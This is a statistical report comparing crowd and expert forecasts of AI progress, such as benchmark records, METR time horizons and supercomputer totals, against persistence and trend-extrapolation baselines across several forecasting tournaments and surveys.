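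The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. If participants' accuracy was normally distributed, the median was about as accurate as the participant at the 84th percentile. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

The comparison found no evidence that the crowd won, but with 38 questions, several of them related, it could easily have missed a small real advantage. The institute's summary omits the size of the gap between the median and either rule, as well as the margin of error around it. It also omits how the trend rule's starting year was chosen and how the rule was applied to yes-or-no events. The starting year can change a trend forecast by a factor of several, as the different doubling times for METR time horizons showed.

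The forecasters had some skill at the task. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put the typical member of the public at the tournament's 3rd percentile. People can differ this much in skill even if none of them beats a simple rule.

### Why combining forecasts may only reach the baseline

Individual forecasters can do worse than a trend rule even when their median forecast almost matches it. In a hypothetical case, suppose a quantity typically ends up about 1.4 points away from its trend, for reasons nobody could foresee, so the trend rule typically misses by 1.4 points. Each person's forecast includes that error plus a personal error of about 3 points, caused by misjudgment or by reading too much into a news story. The typical individual miss is then √(1.4² + 3²), or 3.3 points.

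If 80 people make such forecasts and their personal errors are independent, taking the median shrinks the personal error from 3 points to about 0.4. The crowd's typical miss is then √(1.4² + 0.4²), or about 1.5 points, which is much smaller than an individual's but still slightly larger than the rule's. To beat the rule, people would need information about which way the quantity will depart from its trend. Adding more forecasters could only remove the remaining 0.4 points of personal error, which would at best match the rule.

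### Slow series and rare events

The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and partly because others were about quantities that change slowly.

When an event has a true probability of 2%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives it 2%, while the no-change rule predicts that it won't happen, which amounts to a probability of zero. If the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the forecaster scores worse than the rule whenever the event doesn't happen, with an error of 0.02², or 0.0004, compared with 0.

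Over many such questions, the forecaster should have a lower average error than the rule, 0.0196 compared with 0.02. But the average advantage is only 0.0004 per question, and all of it comes from the 2% of cases in which the event occurs. In a set of 20 independent questions like this, there is a 67% chance that no event occurs and the rule gets a perfect score. A tournament about catastrophes will include many such questions, and failing to beat "no change" on them is very weak evidence about the forecasters' skill.

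Trend extrapolation is also hard to beat on slow series. If a quantity rarely strays far from its trend, there is hardly any error for a forecaster to remove, and a small misjudgment is enough to make the forecast less accurate than the extrapolation.

Simple baselines can make large errors when AI scores move fast. If a benchmark record rises by 25 points in two years, the no-change rule misses by 25, and a trend fitted to a few early scores might easily miss by 10. Someone who understands the technology could improve on both. But a crowd that shares a mistaken belief, such as that progress is about to slow, can also lose to a baseline by a wide margin, and taking the median forecast won't correct the shared error.

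The tournament's average therefore doesn't show whether the crowd beat the trend on AI questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight of the 38 questions were about AI. If the crowd's error were 0.6 larger than the trend's on each of those and 0.16 smaller on each of the other 30, the two would tie overall. The institute's summary gives no separate baseline result for AI, so it doesn't rule out something similar.

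### What the tournament forecast about AI

The forecasts of AI progress were much too low. Three questions were about record scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages. Another was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave the actual outcomes.

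| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Record on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Record on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Record on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts put about two and a half times as much probability on the AI outcomes as superforecasters did. But across all the resolved questions, the institute found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Averaging across all questions nearly erased a sizeable difference on AI, and it could have done the same to a difference between the crowd and the trend.

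These were also not four separate surprises, since better language models raised all the scores.

Forecasters can give a low probability to an event that then happens and still beat a simple rule. Both groups did so on the Olympiad, though the superforecasters only barely. No AI system had won gold before, so a no-change rule would have given it a 0% chance, for a squared error of 1. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% had a squared error of 0.95, and the other group's forecast of 8.6% had one of 0.84. There was no series of earlier medals from which to extrapolate a trend.

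MATH may have gone the other way, because a no-change forecast would have started from the 50% record that many superforecasters had apparently overlooked.

Forecasts of spending suggest that participants didn't merely overlook the trends in AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's medians with growth rates that Epoch AI estimated for its model of AI timelines. Epoch AI put annual growth in spending on the largest training runs at 34% to 91%, while superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and experts 6% to 20%. For algorithmic progress, measured in powers of ten per year, Epoch AI's range was 0.21 to 0.65, compared with 0.09 to 0.2 for superforecasters and 0.15 to 0.23 for experts.

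Some teams argued that spending couldn't keep rising at its recent rate for much longer. Others thought that training costs had been stable at around $10 million, or that falling hardware prices and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size. A forecast this far below the trend assumes a large slowdown, and it is more accurate than the trend only if growth slows by more than half as much as the crowd expected.

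The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the two groups' median forecasts were $4.50 and $3.50. Participants were therefore not pessimistic about technology in general, and scaling all their forecasts up or down wouldn't have fixed their errors.

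### Why the two tests disagree

The fairest comparison is between the combined forecasts, since CSET didn't report how individuals on Foretell did against the projection.

| | Foretell | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| When people forecast | Sometimes during the period in question | By October 31, 2022 |
| Wait until the outcome | Mostly weeks or months | Around two years or more |
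| Resolved questions | 16 metrics with past values | 38, including rare events |
| Combined forecast | Mean | Median |
| Baseline | Exponential smoothing | No change and trend extrapolation |
| Combined forecast against the trend | Lower average error | No evidence of an advantage |

Timing probably explains much of the disagreement. By October, someone forecasting that year's trade has seen much of the year and knows about any crisis under way, while a projection from annual figures uses none of that information. But current events help much less in predicting what will happen in two years, and tournament participants could not revise their forecasts later. If this explanation is right, the Foretell crowd's advantage came largely from having more recent information, and a rule with the same monthly data might have matched it.

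The results also depend on the year. Foretell's projection failed badly on several series that had broken from their past trends, and the crowd could see the breaks happening. In the tournament, many of the trends continued. A crowd should have the largest advantage over a trend rule when a break has started but doesn't yet show in the historical data, and 2020 was an extreme case of this.

The difference in questions also favoured Foretell's crowd. All 16 of Foretell's metrics had past data and could rise or fall, so judgment could usually help. CSET had chosen them to track US–China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry, both of which it thought might change course. Forecasters had almost no chance to beat a no-change rule on the tournament's rare events.

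Differences in baseline are harder to assess. The tournament compared its participants with two simple rules, while Foretell used only one. Foretell's rule did poorly on trade, where persistence (repeating an old value) would have been nearly perfect. If CSET had run persistence on all 16 metrics, the crowd's lead might have been smaller, though persistence would probably have failed on remote jobs too.

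How each organisation combined forecasts probably didn't matter much, since a mean and a median both cancel individual errors. The forecasters' ability doesn't explain the result either. Foretell relied mostly on graduate students, while the tournament recruited superforecasters and specialists, so the tournament should have had the advantage. But Foretell gave its forecasters the past values for every metric, so they could start from the trend and concentrate on how far to depart from it. This may have prevented mistakes like the one on MATH.

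The tournament is the more relevant test for AI capabilities because it included questions about benchmark records and its forecasts looked about two years ahead. Foretell's positive result applies more to short-range forecasts of hiring, funding and research output. Neither test compared a crowd with a trend on a reasonably large set of AI capability questions.

Most later surveys provide forecasts and outcomes but no baseline. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the record on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 figure on one quarter's set of problems. In the survey of 2025 forecasts, Epoch AI found that the median forecast was 20 points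 too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. It suggested that this was partly because respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and partly because they had overestimated companies' reluctance to report high scores on a test of hacking skills.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It includes questions on US spending on computer research and development, software and information services' share of US GDP, and labour force participation in rich countries. All three have long historical series, so anyone can calculate the trend forecasts now, using only data published by October 31, 2022.

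## Have crowds beaten extrapolation on benchmark scores?

Crowds have usually forecast benchmark records better than persistence, which uses the latest record as the forecast, but their results against trend extrapolation are mixed. Pimpale and colleagues published trend forecasts for three of the benchmarks that a crowd also forecast. All other baselines below were calculated for this report from published scores.

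The record score on a benchmark can't fall, so a crowd can do worse than a persistence forecast, which assumes the record won't change, only by overestimating progress. Crowds have more often underestimated it.

### Hypermind's forecasts for 2022

Forecasters in Steinhardt's Hypermind contest predicted the record scores on four benchmarks as of June 30, 2022, and underestimated three of them. They expected 12.7% on MATH, where the record was 50.3%, and 57.1% on MMLU, where it was about 68%. They expected 73.0% on Something Something v2, a test of recognising actions in short videos, and the record was somewhat higher. They expected 70.4% on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system can recognise small pictures altered to fool it, but progress was slower than they predicted.

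On MATH, a persistence forecast would have been 6.9%, missing by 43.4 points. The crowd missed by 37.6 points, which gives it a skill score of 0.13, or 0.26 with errors measured in logits. The crowd therefore beat persistence, but its forecast was still very poor. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell in the far tail of the crowd's distribution. The same forecasters had expected the MATH record to take about four years to pass 50%, until 2025, but it took less than one.

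A trend baseline would have been little help on MATH because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. When people made their forecasts, the only results seem to have come from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3. Anyone extrapolating from those would probably have predicted a rise of a few points, much as the crowd did.

Carelessness and a restrictive website don't fully explain the crowd's miss. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the top MATH score for 2026. Its members used software that let them enter any distribution. The 50.3% result from 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast, so they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the top score would be higher than that in 2026.

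Persistence could have beaten the crowd on only one of the four benchmarks, adversarial CIFAR-10. It did if the record rose by less than half as much as the crowd expected. The crowd's errors went in both directions, so making every forecast more optimistic by a fixed amount wouldn't have corrected them.

Nearly all of the rise on MATH came from one model, Google's Minerva. When a single release can add 43 points, the accuracy of a forecast for a particular day depends heavily on whether such a release comes out by then. Past scores provide very little information about when that will happen, and most forecasters don't have much either.

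### A better result in 2023

The next round, in July 2022, was harder because the MATH record had just jumped from 6.9% to 50.3%. Forecasters had to predict how much further it would rise by the following June. It rose to 69.6%.

Persistence would have missed by 19 points. The trend baseline, which repeats the previous year's rise, would have forecast about 93% on the logit scale or 94% on a linear scale and missed by about 24 points. It would have done worse than persistence because repeating the previous year's rise meant adding another jump the size of Minerva's.

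Metaculus did much better than either rule. The result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published that July. The Metaculus forecast on the same date was very similar but slightly higher, so its median was probably only a few points above the result. This is the clearest case discussed here of a crowd beating a trend, although the trend had only two data points.

Steinhardt's reasoning suggests how judgment can help after a jump in scores. He listed specific ways to improve on Minerva, such as a larger model or more mathematical training data, and could easily imagine some of them adding 14 points. The record rose by about 19 points. Most of the improvements on his list did happen, though he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. A list like this can give a forecaster reason to expect a much smaller gain next year than last year, which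 a trend line fitted to two scores can't do.

Hypermind's crowd did worse on MMLU. In July 2022, its median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74.2%. GPT-4 then set a record far outside Hypermind's range. That result was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and Metaculus had expected slightly more progress than he had.

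Hypermind's forecasters even had an extra month of information, because their question closed on August 14. They did well on MATH, where their range was narrower than Metaculus's and still included the result. But the two crowds' forecasts were so far apart on MMLU that the choice of crowd can determine whether crowd forecasts beat a baseline.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A larger set of forecasts comes from the AI Digest survey, which asked people in the winter of 2024–25 to predict the top scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, recruited the 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group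 was far more optimistic about AI progress than most people.

The table compares their median forecasts with persistence. It uses the highest starting scores reported by the time the survey closed, to make persistence as strong a baseline as possible. On RE-Bench, which doesn't score in percentages, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of an expert's reference solution.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Crowd's error | Persistence error |
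|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench | 45% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |

The crowd beat persistence on all five benchmarks. On the four scored in percentages, its errors averaged 10.1 points against 27.8 for persistence, a skill score of 0.64. But four of the five outcomes were above the crowd's forecast, so the crowd was almost certain to beat persistence on those. SWE-bench Verified was the only real test, and the crowd's error there was only 2.1 points smaller than that of persistence.

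Even that narrow margin depends on a score that probably shouldn't count. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that OpenAI's reported 71.7% for its o3 model took the best of five attempts at each problem, while the survey accepted only single attempts. Under the survey's rules, the record was 55% when the survey opened and 62% at the end of December. A persistence forecast of 62% misses by 18.9 points, and the crowd beats it comfortably.

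The scores used to judge the forecasts are also imperfect. The final RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth rely on live web pages, so scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the crowd's error.

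### The same benchmarks against a trend

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three of these benchmarks for January 2026 by extrapolating from release dates to Elo ratings, and then from Elo ratings to scores. The best SWE-bench score they mention, 62.2%, matches the record at the end of December 2024, so they and the survey's respondents seem to have had similar information. For OSWorld, the table gives a range calculated from the benchmark's 2024 scores.

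| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85–87% | 88% | 80.9% | Trend |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | Trend |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Crowd |
| OSWorld | 54–70% | 60% | 72.6% | Depends on the dates |

(Pimpale and colleagues give both 85% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified in different parts of their paper.)

Extrapolating the trend was slightly more accurate than the crowd on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The trend missed by 4 to 6 points on SWE-bench and the crowd by 7, while on Cybench the trend missed by 16 points and the crowd by 20. Both times the crowd departed from the trend in the wrong direction. Its forecast was slightly above the trend on SWE-bench, where progress turned out slower than the trend, and slightly below it on Cybench, where progress was much faster.

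The crowd's win on RE-Bench was far larger, but the crowd forecast and the trend forecast were for different things. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated from tests in which METR hadn't tried very hard to get the best performance out of each model, and warned that this might make their forecast too low. The survey's starting score of 0.61, by contrast, came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 128 attempts at each task and keeping the best.

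A line through two scores that METR obtained with those 128 attempts matches the survey's question more closely. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 0.39, and the upgraded version released that October scored 0.61. Extending the line to the end of 2025 gives 1.38, which is 0.25 above the actual result of 1.13. The crowd's forecast of 1.1 was still much closer.

People who extrapolated may deserve some of the credit for that. Epoch AI found that, among respondents who explained their RE-Bench forecasts, those who predicted between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more than others on past rates of improvement. They disagreed about those rates, which isn't surprising with so few data points. A crowd forecast can average many people's extrapolations, whereas a baseline is limited to one or two.

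### How two dates change the OSWorld trend

OSWorld shows how much a new benchmark's trend can depend on a small choice. The best system scored 12.24% when the benchmark came out in April 2024, and the record at the end of the year was 24.5%. On the logit scale, the record rose by 0.84, from −1.97 to −1.13.

If we treat that rise as taking eight months, from the end of April to the end of December, the rate is 1.27 logits a year. Another year at that rate would bring the record to 0.14 logits, or 54%. The crowd forecast 60%, so it beat this trend by about 6 points.

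But the 24.5% system may have come out well before the end of December. If it was out by the end of October, the same rise took only six months. The rate is then 1.69 logits a year, and continuing it for the remaining 14 months gives 70%. That forecast misses by less than 3 points and easily beats the crowd.

A third option uses the 22.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in October from screenshots alone, and gives 59%, almost the same as the crowd's forecast. Both scores used for the trend were public, so a fair comparison would start by looking up their publication dates. Even then, a slope from two scores is too uncertain for the crowd's result on this benchmark to mean much.

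The respondents were also unsure about OSWorld, for different reasons. Those with high forecasts saw the remaining failures as engineering problems that companies could fix with enough effort. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks depended on interpreting images, which language models did poorly. Epoch AI thinks the second group overstated this dependence, because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface.

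### Forecasts before and after o3

The crowd's median forecast for FrontierMath was off by only 0.7 points, which looks like its best result, but the median combines answers given before and after OpenAI announced o3, so respondents had different information. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and the announcement came partway through. o3 reportedly scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%.

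According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 respondents made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 made them after it. Epoch AI puts the earlier group's median on FrontierMath about 30 points below the result and the later group's about 10 points above it. That makes the two medians roughly 11% and 51%. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%", but it must mean percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3 had already passed the earlier median.)

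Neither group was close to 40.7%. The overall median landed there because one group was too low, the other was too high, and their sizes happened to balance the errors. If OpenAI had announced o3 a week earlier or later, the proportion of forecasts from each group would have changed, and the overall forecast would probably have been worse.

A fairer comparison scores each group against the record available when it made its forecasts. Before o3, persistence would have missed by 39 points and the crowd missed by about 30, a skill score of roughly 0.2. After o3, persistence missed by 17 points and the crowd by about 10, a skill score of 0.4. Both groups beat persistence, but by much less than the overall median suggests.

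Epoch AI says that forecasters reacted slightly too strongly to o3. The later group seems to have mostly treated o3's score as a new starting point, as a random walk would, instead of extrapolating the jump, but then expected too much further progress. On the logit scale, the earlier group expected the record to rise by about 1.8 over the following year, and the later group expected a rise of about 1.2 from the new record of 24%. The actual rise from 24% was 0.8.

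A trend fitted through the jump would have been useless. Going from 2% to 24% within a month is a rise of 2.7 logits, and one more month at that rate would take the record to 83%. A forecaster needs a slope from elsewhere, such as OSWorld's slower 2024 rate of 1.27 logits a year. Applying that rate to a starting score of 24% gives 53%, which is almost the same as the later group's forecast but slightly less accurate.

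The starting score was uncertain. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI's tests decided the final result. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. If the survey had shown that figure, respondents might have given lower forecasts, which would have helped the later group.

Deeper analysis didn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI's review describes its author's own forecast from May 2025, that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and that even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of those would score around 75%. Simulations of benchmark progress also supported a high forecast. In hindsight, he thinks the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems AI systems could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess the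 answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

Forecasting close to the deadline did not ensure accuracy either. In late October 2025, traders in the Manifold version of *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 57% chance that the record would finish below 35%, and only 9% to the range from 40% to 45%, where the survey's result fell. The outcome they favoured meant little change, since OpenAI had reported 32%. The Metaculus question with the same title had an estimate of 42.4%, very close to the result, though from only 22 forecasters.

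### Why forecasters missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

The crowd's largest error was on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Epoch AI found that one reason was that forecasters neglected the trend. Another was a mistake in the survey question, which gave the record score as 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1 model.

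That mistake could explain about half of the crowd's error. The median forecast of 62% is 1.1 logits above 35%. The same rise from 45% gives 71%, which would have missed by 11 points instead of 20. This assumes that respondents thought about growth from the current record, but some may simply have picked a number that seemed high enough.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents' forecasts were too high. They predicted scores of around 90%, close to the benchmark's practical maximum, and gave good reasons for expecting fast progress. Some argued that coding problems suited reasoning models, and others that companies worked especially hard on this benchmark because they featured it in their announcements. Several pointed out that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve.

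Epoch AI agrees with most of this reasoning and finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%. It estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, which isn't enough to explain a record of 81%. But even counting every problem that any model it tested has solved, the total is only 87%, which is below the crowd's median of 88%.

Other forecasts were also too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% by the middle of that year. The best actual score by then was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Pimpale and colleagues' forecast was too high by a smaller margin. They assumed that scores could reach 100%, and a lower ceiling would probably have made their forecast more accurate.

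Respondents who expected machines to outperform all human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later scored slightly better, but the difference could easily have been luck (p = 0.39).

### How often the ranges contained the result

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About four in ten did so on each benchmark question.

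| Benchmark | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |

Across all 684 ranges, 81% contained the actual result, almost exactly the share that should have, so the respondents seem to have judged their uncertainty roughly correctly. They did much better than the Hypermind forecasts for 2022, where the results for MATH and MMLU fell far out in the tails.

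Still, the 684 ranges cover only five outcomes. If the score on one more benchmark had been as unexpected as Cybench's, the pooled figure would have dropped noticeably. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests. A trend baseline with sensible error margins might have had the same coverage, but nobody has checked.

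### METR's 80% time horizon

More recent forecasts concern a stricter version of the METR time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's time horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%.

In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The table compares the panel's median forecasts with several baselines, each starting from 1.5 hours and running for the 255 days to December 31.

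| Forecast | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.5 hours |
| LEAP public | 3 hours |
| LEAP experts | 3.4 hours |
| Trend, doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Trend, repeating the growth since GPT-5 | 5.4 hours |
| Trend, doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Trend, doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |

The experts' median matches the seven-month trend almost exactly. That was METR's original estimate for the years since 2019, but by April 2026 it was out of date. In January, METR had published the 131-day figure for models since 2023. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of the project's forecasters had also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. METR calculates these doubling times at 50% success, but it says the trends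 at 50% and 80% are very similar.

The 80% series supports the same conclusion. It rose from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 to 90 minutes in April 2026, a 3.6-fold increase in about eight and a half months, though the two values aren't perfectly comparable because METR changed its tasks in January. Another 3.6-fold increase over the same length of time would give 5.4 hours by the end of the year. A forecaster in April would therefore have had good reason to choose a baseline between 5 and 6.5 hours, well above the panel's forecasts.

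There were reasons to expect slower growth. Nguyen and Fithian estimated, though only in October, that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. This suggests that the 80% record had just passed through a range where doublings took little progress, and that further doublings should take more. Extrapolations of this series had also overshot before. In tdo's thread, a reader noted that the curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, more than twice the record the following April. The AI Futures Project later found an error in that graph. Actual growth ran at 0.66 times the pace in the original graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a corrected version.

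Three days before the survey closed, a new model nearly reached the panel's forecast. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, double the previous record. The experts' forecast then implied only about 10% more growth over almost eight months, which would take about four weeks at the seven-month doubling rate.

A change in METR's method could have closed the gap without a new model. In March, a METR analysis suggested that 80% time horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, although anything from no change to a 50% increase was plausible. A 20% increase would raise Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon to 3.7 hours.

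METR's newest results, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November, suggest that the record has grown a good deal since then. Faisal (2026) reported at the time, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of those tasks was doubling every 3.6 months.

If the work-week figure is for 50% success, it suggests an 80% time horizon of a little over 7 hours, since GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon and a work week is 40 hours. This conversion is rough because the ratio may differ for newer models, and the November tasks are not the ones METR used in the spring. But the trend still looks likely to be closer, because the experts' forecast beats the 131-day trend only if the 80% horizon at the end of the year is below about 4.4 hours, the midpoint between the two forecasts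 on a log scale.

The panel's longer-range forecasts imply an even sharper slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. The corresponding year was 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or in February 2027 if it doubled every four months. If the rough estimate of 7 hours is right, the record is already close to eight hours.

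### Forecasts that resolve at the end of 2026

AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. Its questions resolve at the end of December, so it has no final results yet. One question is about the doubling time of METR's time horizons, and Manifold has a prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*

In March 2026, traders there gave a 53% chance that the doubling time would be under four months. Their median was about 3.9 months, compared with 4.3 months for METR's trend since 2023, so they expected growth to speed up. Faisal reports 3.6 months for November, which is also shorter than the trend. The final figure could still differ, because the market will be resolved with a best-fit estimate based on the models available on December 31.

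About a month later, the LEAP experts made a forecast implying a doubling time of roughly seven months on the stricter version of the same measure. The traders may follow METR's work more closely. The wording of the questions may also have mattered, since the traders forecast the growth rate directly while the LEAP experts forecast a number of hours. A forecaster can easily think that going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 is bold without working out the growth rate it assumes.

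## Have crowds beaten extrapolation on compute, revenue and other growth figures?

Computing power, revenue and paper counts suit log-linear extrapolation better than benchmark scores do, because they have no ceiling and often have a much longer history. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. But errors can also compound without a ceiling. If the growth factor is 30% too high each year, the forecast after five years is almost four times the true value.

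Crowds have a mixed record on these figures. They were less accurate than extrapolating recent trends for supercomputers, but more accurate than the best-known trend for training compute. They underestimated AI revenue by almost half.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from a Metaculus tournament funded by Open Philanthropy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. These questions covered benchmarks, hardware, the number of new preprints, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

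Prieto tested for bias by checking where each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. If a crowd is unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across its distributions. They were spread evenly when all the questions were combined, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though that could have been chance.

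The crowd's average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus, on a scale where a flat distribution scores zero and higher is better. Prize money evidently didn't produce unusually good forecasts, although the questions may have been harder than most. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat distribution. Forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

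Prieto didn't compare the crowd with a trend, but in forecasting the number of papers, the two would probably have made much the same mistake. The crowd expected about 9,600 preprints on language processing in the year to January 2022, and there were about 8,100. It expected 19,700 on computer vision, and there were 17,200. Growth was weaker than in previous years, and the crowd seems to have assumed the earlier growth would continue.

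### Supercomputer totals

For three of the tournament's questions, forecasters predicted the combined performance of all 500 computers on the TOP500 list, in exaflops (10^18 calculations per second). Enough past figures were available to them at the time to extrapolate a trend.

The combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers was 0.67 exaflops in November 2016 and 0.85 in November 2017, according to TOP500. It rose to 1.42 in November 2018 (DatacenterDynamics), 1.65 in November 2019 (TOP500, 2019) and 2.43 in November 2020. The November 2020 list was the latest available when the forecasting windows closed in early 2021.

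The table applies three rules to these totals. The two-year trend continues the 31% annual growth since November 2018. The full-history trend starts from the first list in 1993, when the total was a little over one millionth of an exaflop, and grows at about 70% a year. Successive lists count as half a year apart.

| List | Crowd | Two-year trend | Full-history trend | Persistence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
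| June 2021 | 3.17 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 2.43 | 2.79 |
| November 2021 | 3.95 | 3.18 | 4.13 | 2.43 | 3.04 |
| November 2022 | 5.42 | 4.16 | 7.03 | 2.43 | 4.86 |

On a log scale, the crowd's typical error was about 18%, compared with 7% for the two-year trend, 31% for the full-history trend and 42% for persistence. The crowd lost to the two-year trend on both 2021 lists and beat it on the 2022 list. Trends based on the last one, three or four years would have beaten the crowd on all three lists.

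A forecaster in early 2021 had good reason to extrapolate from recent years rather than the full history. Growth had been below 70% in each of the previous four years. TOP500 had said in 2017 that growth was well below its long-term rate, and TOP500 (2020) described the curve as flattening. Yet the crowd's forecast for June 2021 exactly matches the full-history trend. Perhaps forecasters gave too much weight to the list's faster growth in earlier decades, or expected a very large new machine to arrive sooner than it did.

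Extrapolating the recent trend missed by only 5%, which was also lucky. Annual growth had varied between 16% and 68% over those four years, so a forecast one year ahead should usually miss by more. The three outcomes are also weak evidence because they come from one series. Still, the crowd's ranges were too narrow. In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)*, the middle half of the community's distribution for November 2021 ran from 3.44 to 4.68, and the outcome was 3.04.

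Asking forecasters directly for a growth rate might have helped with METR time horizons, but it made little difference here. In Metaculus' *What will the mean of the year-over-year growth rate*, the community's median forecast for average annual growth in the three years to November 2023 was 51%, and the question resolved at 38%. Average growth had been 37% in the three years to November 2019 and 44% in the three years to November 2020, so repeating either figure would have been more accurate than the crowd.

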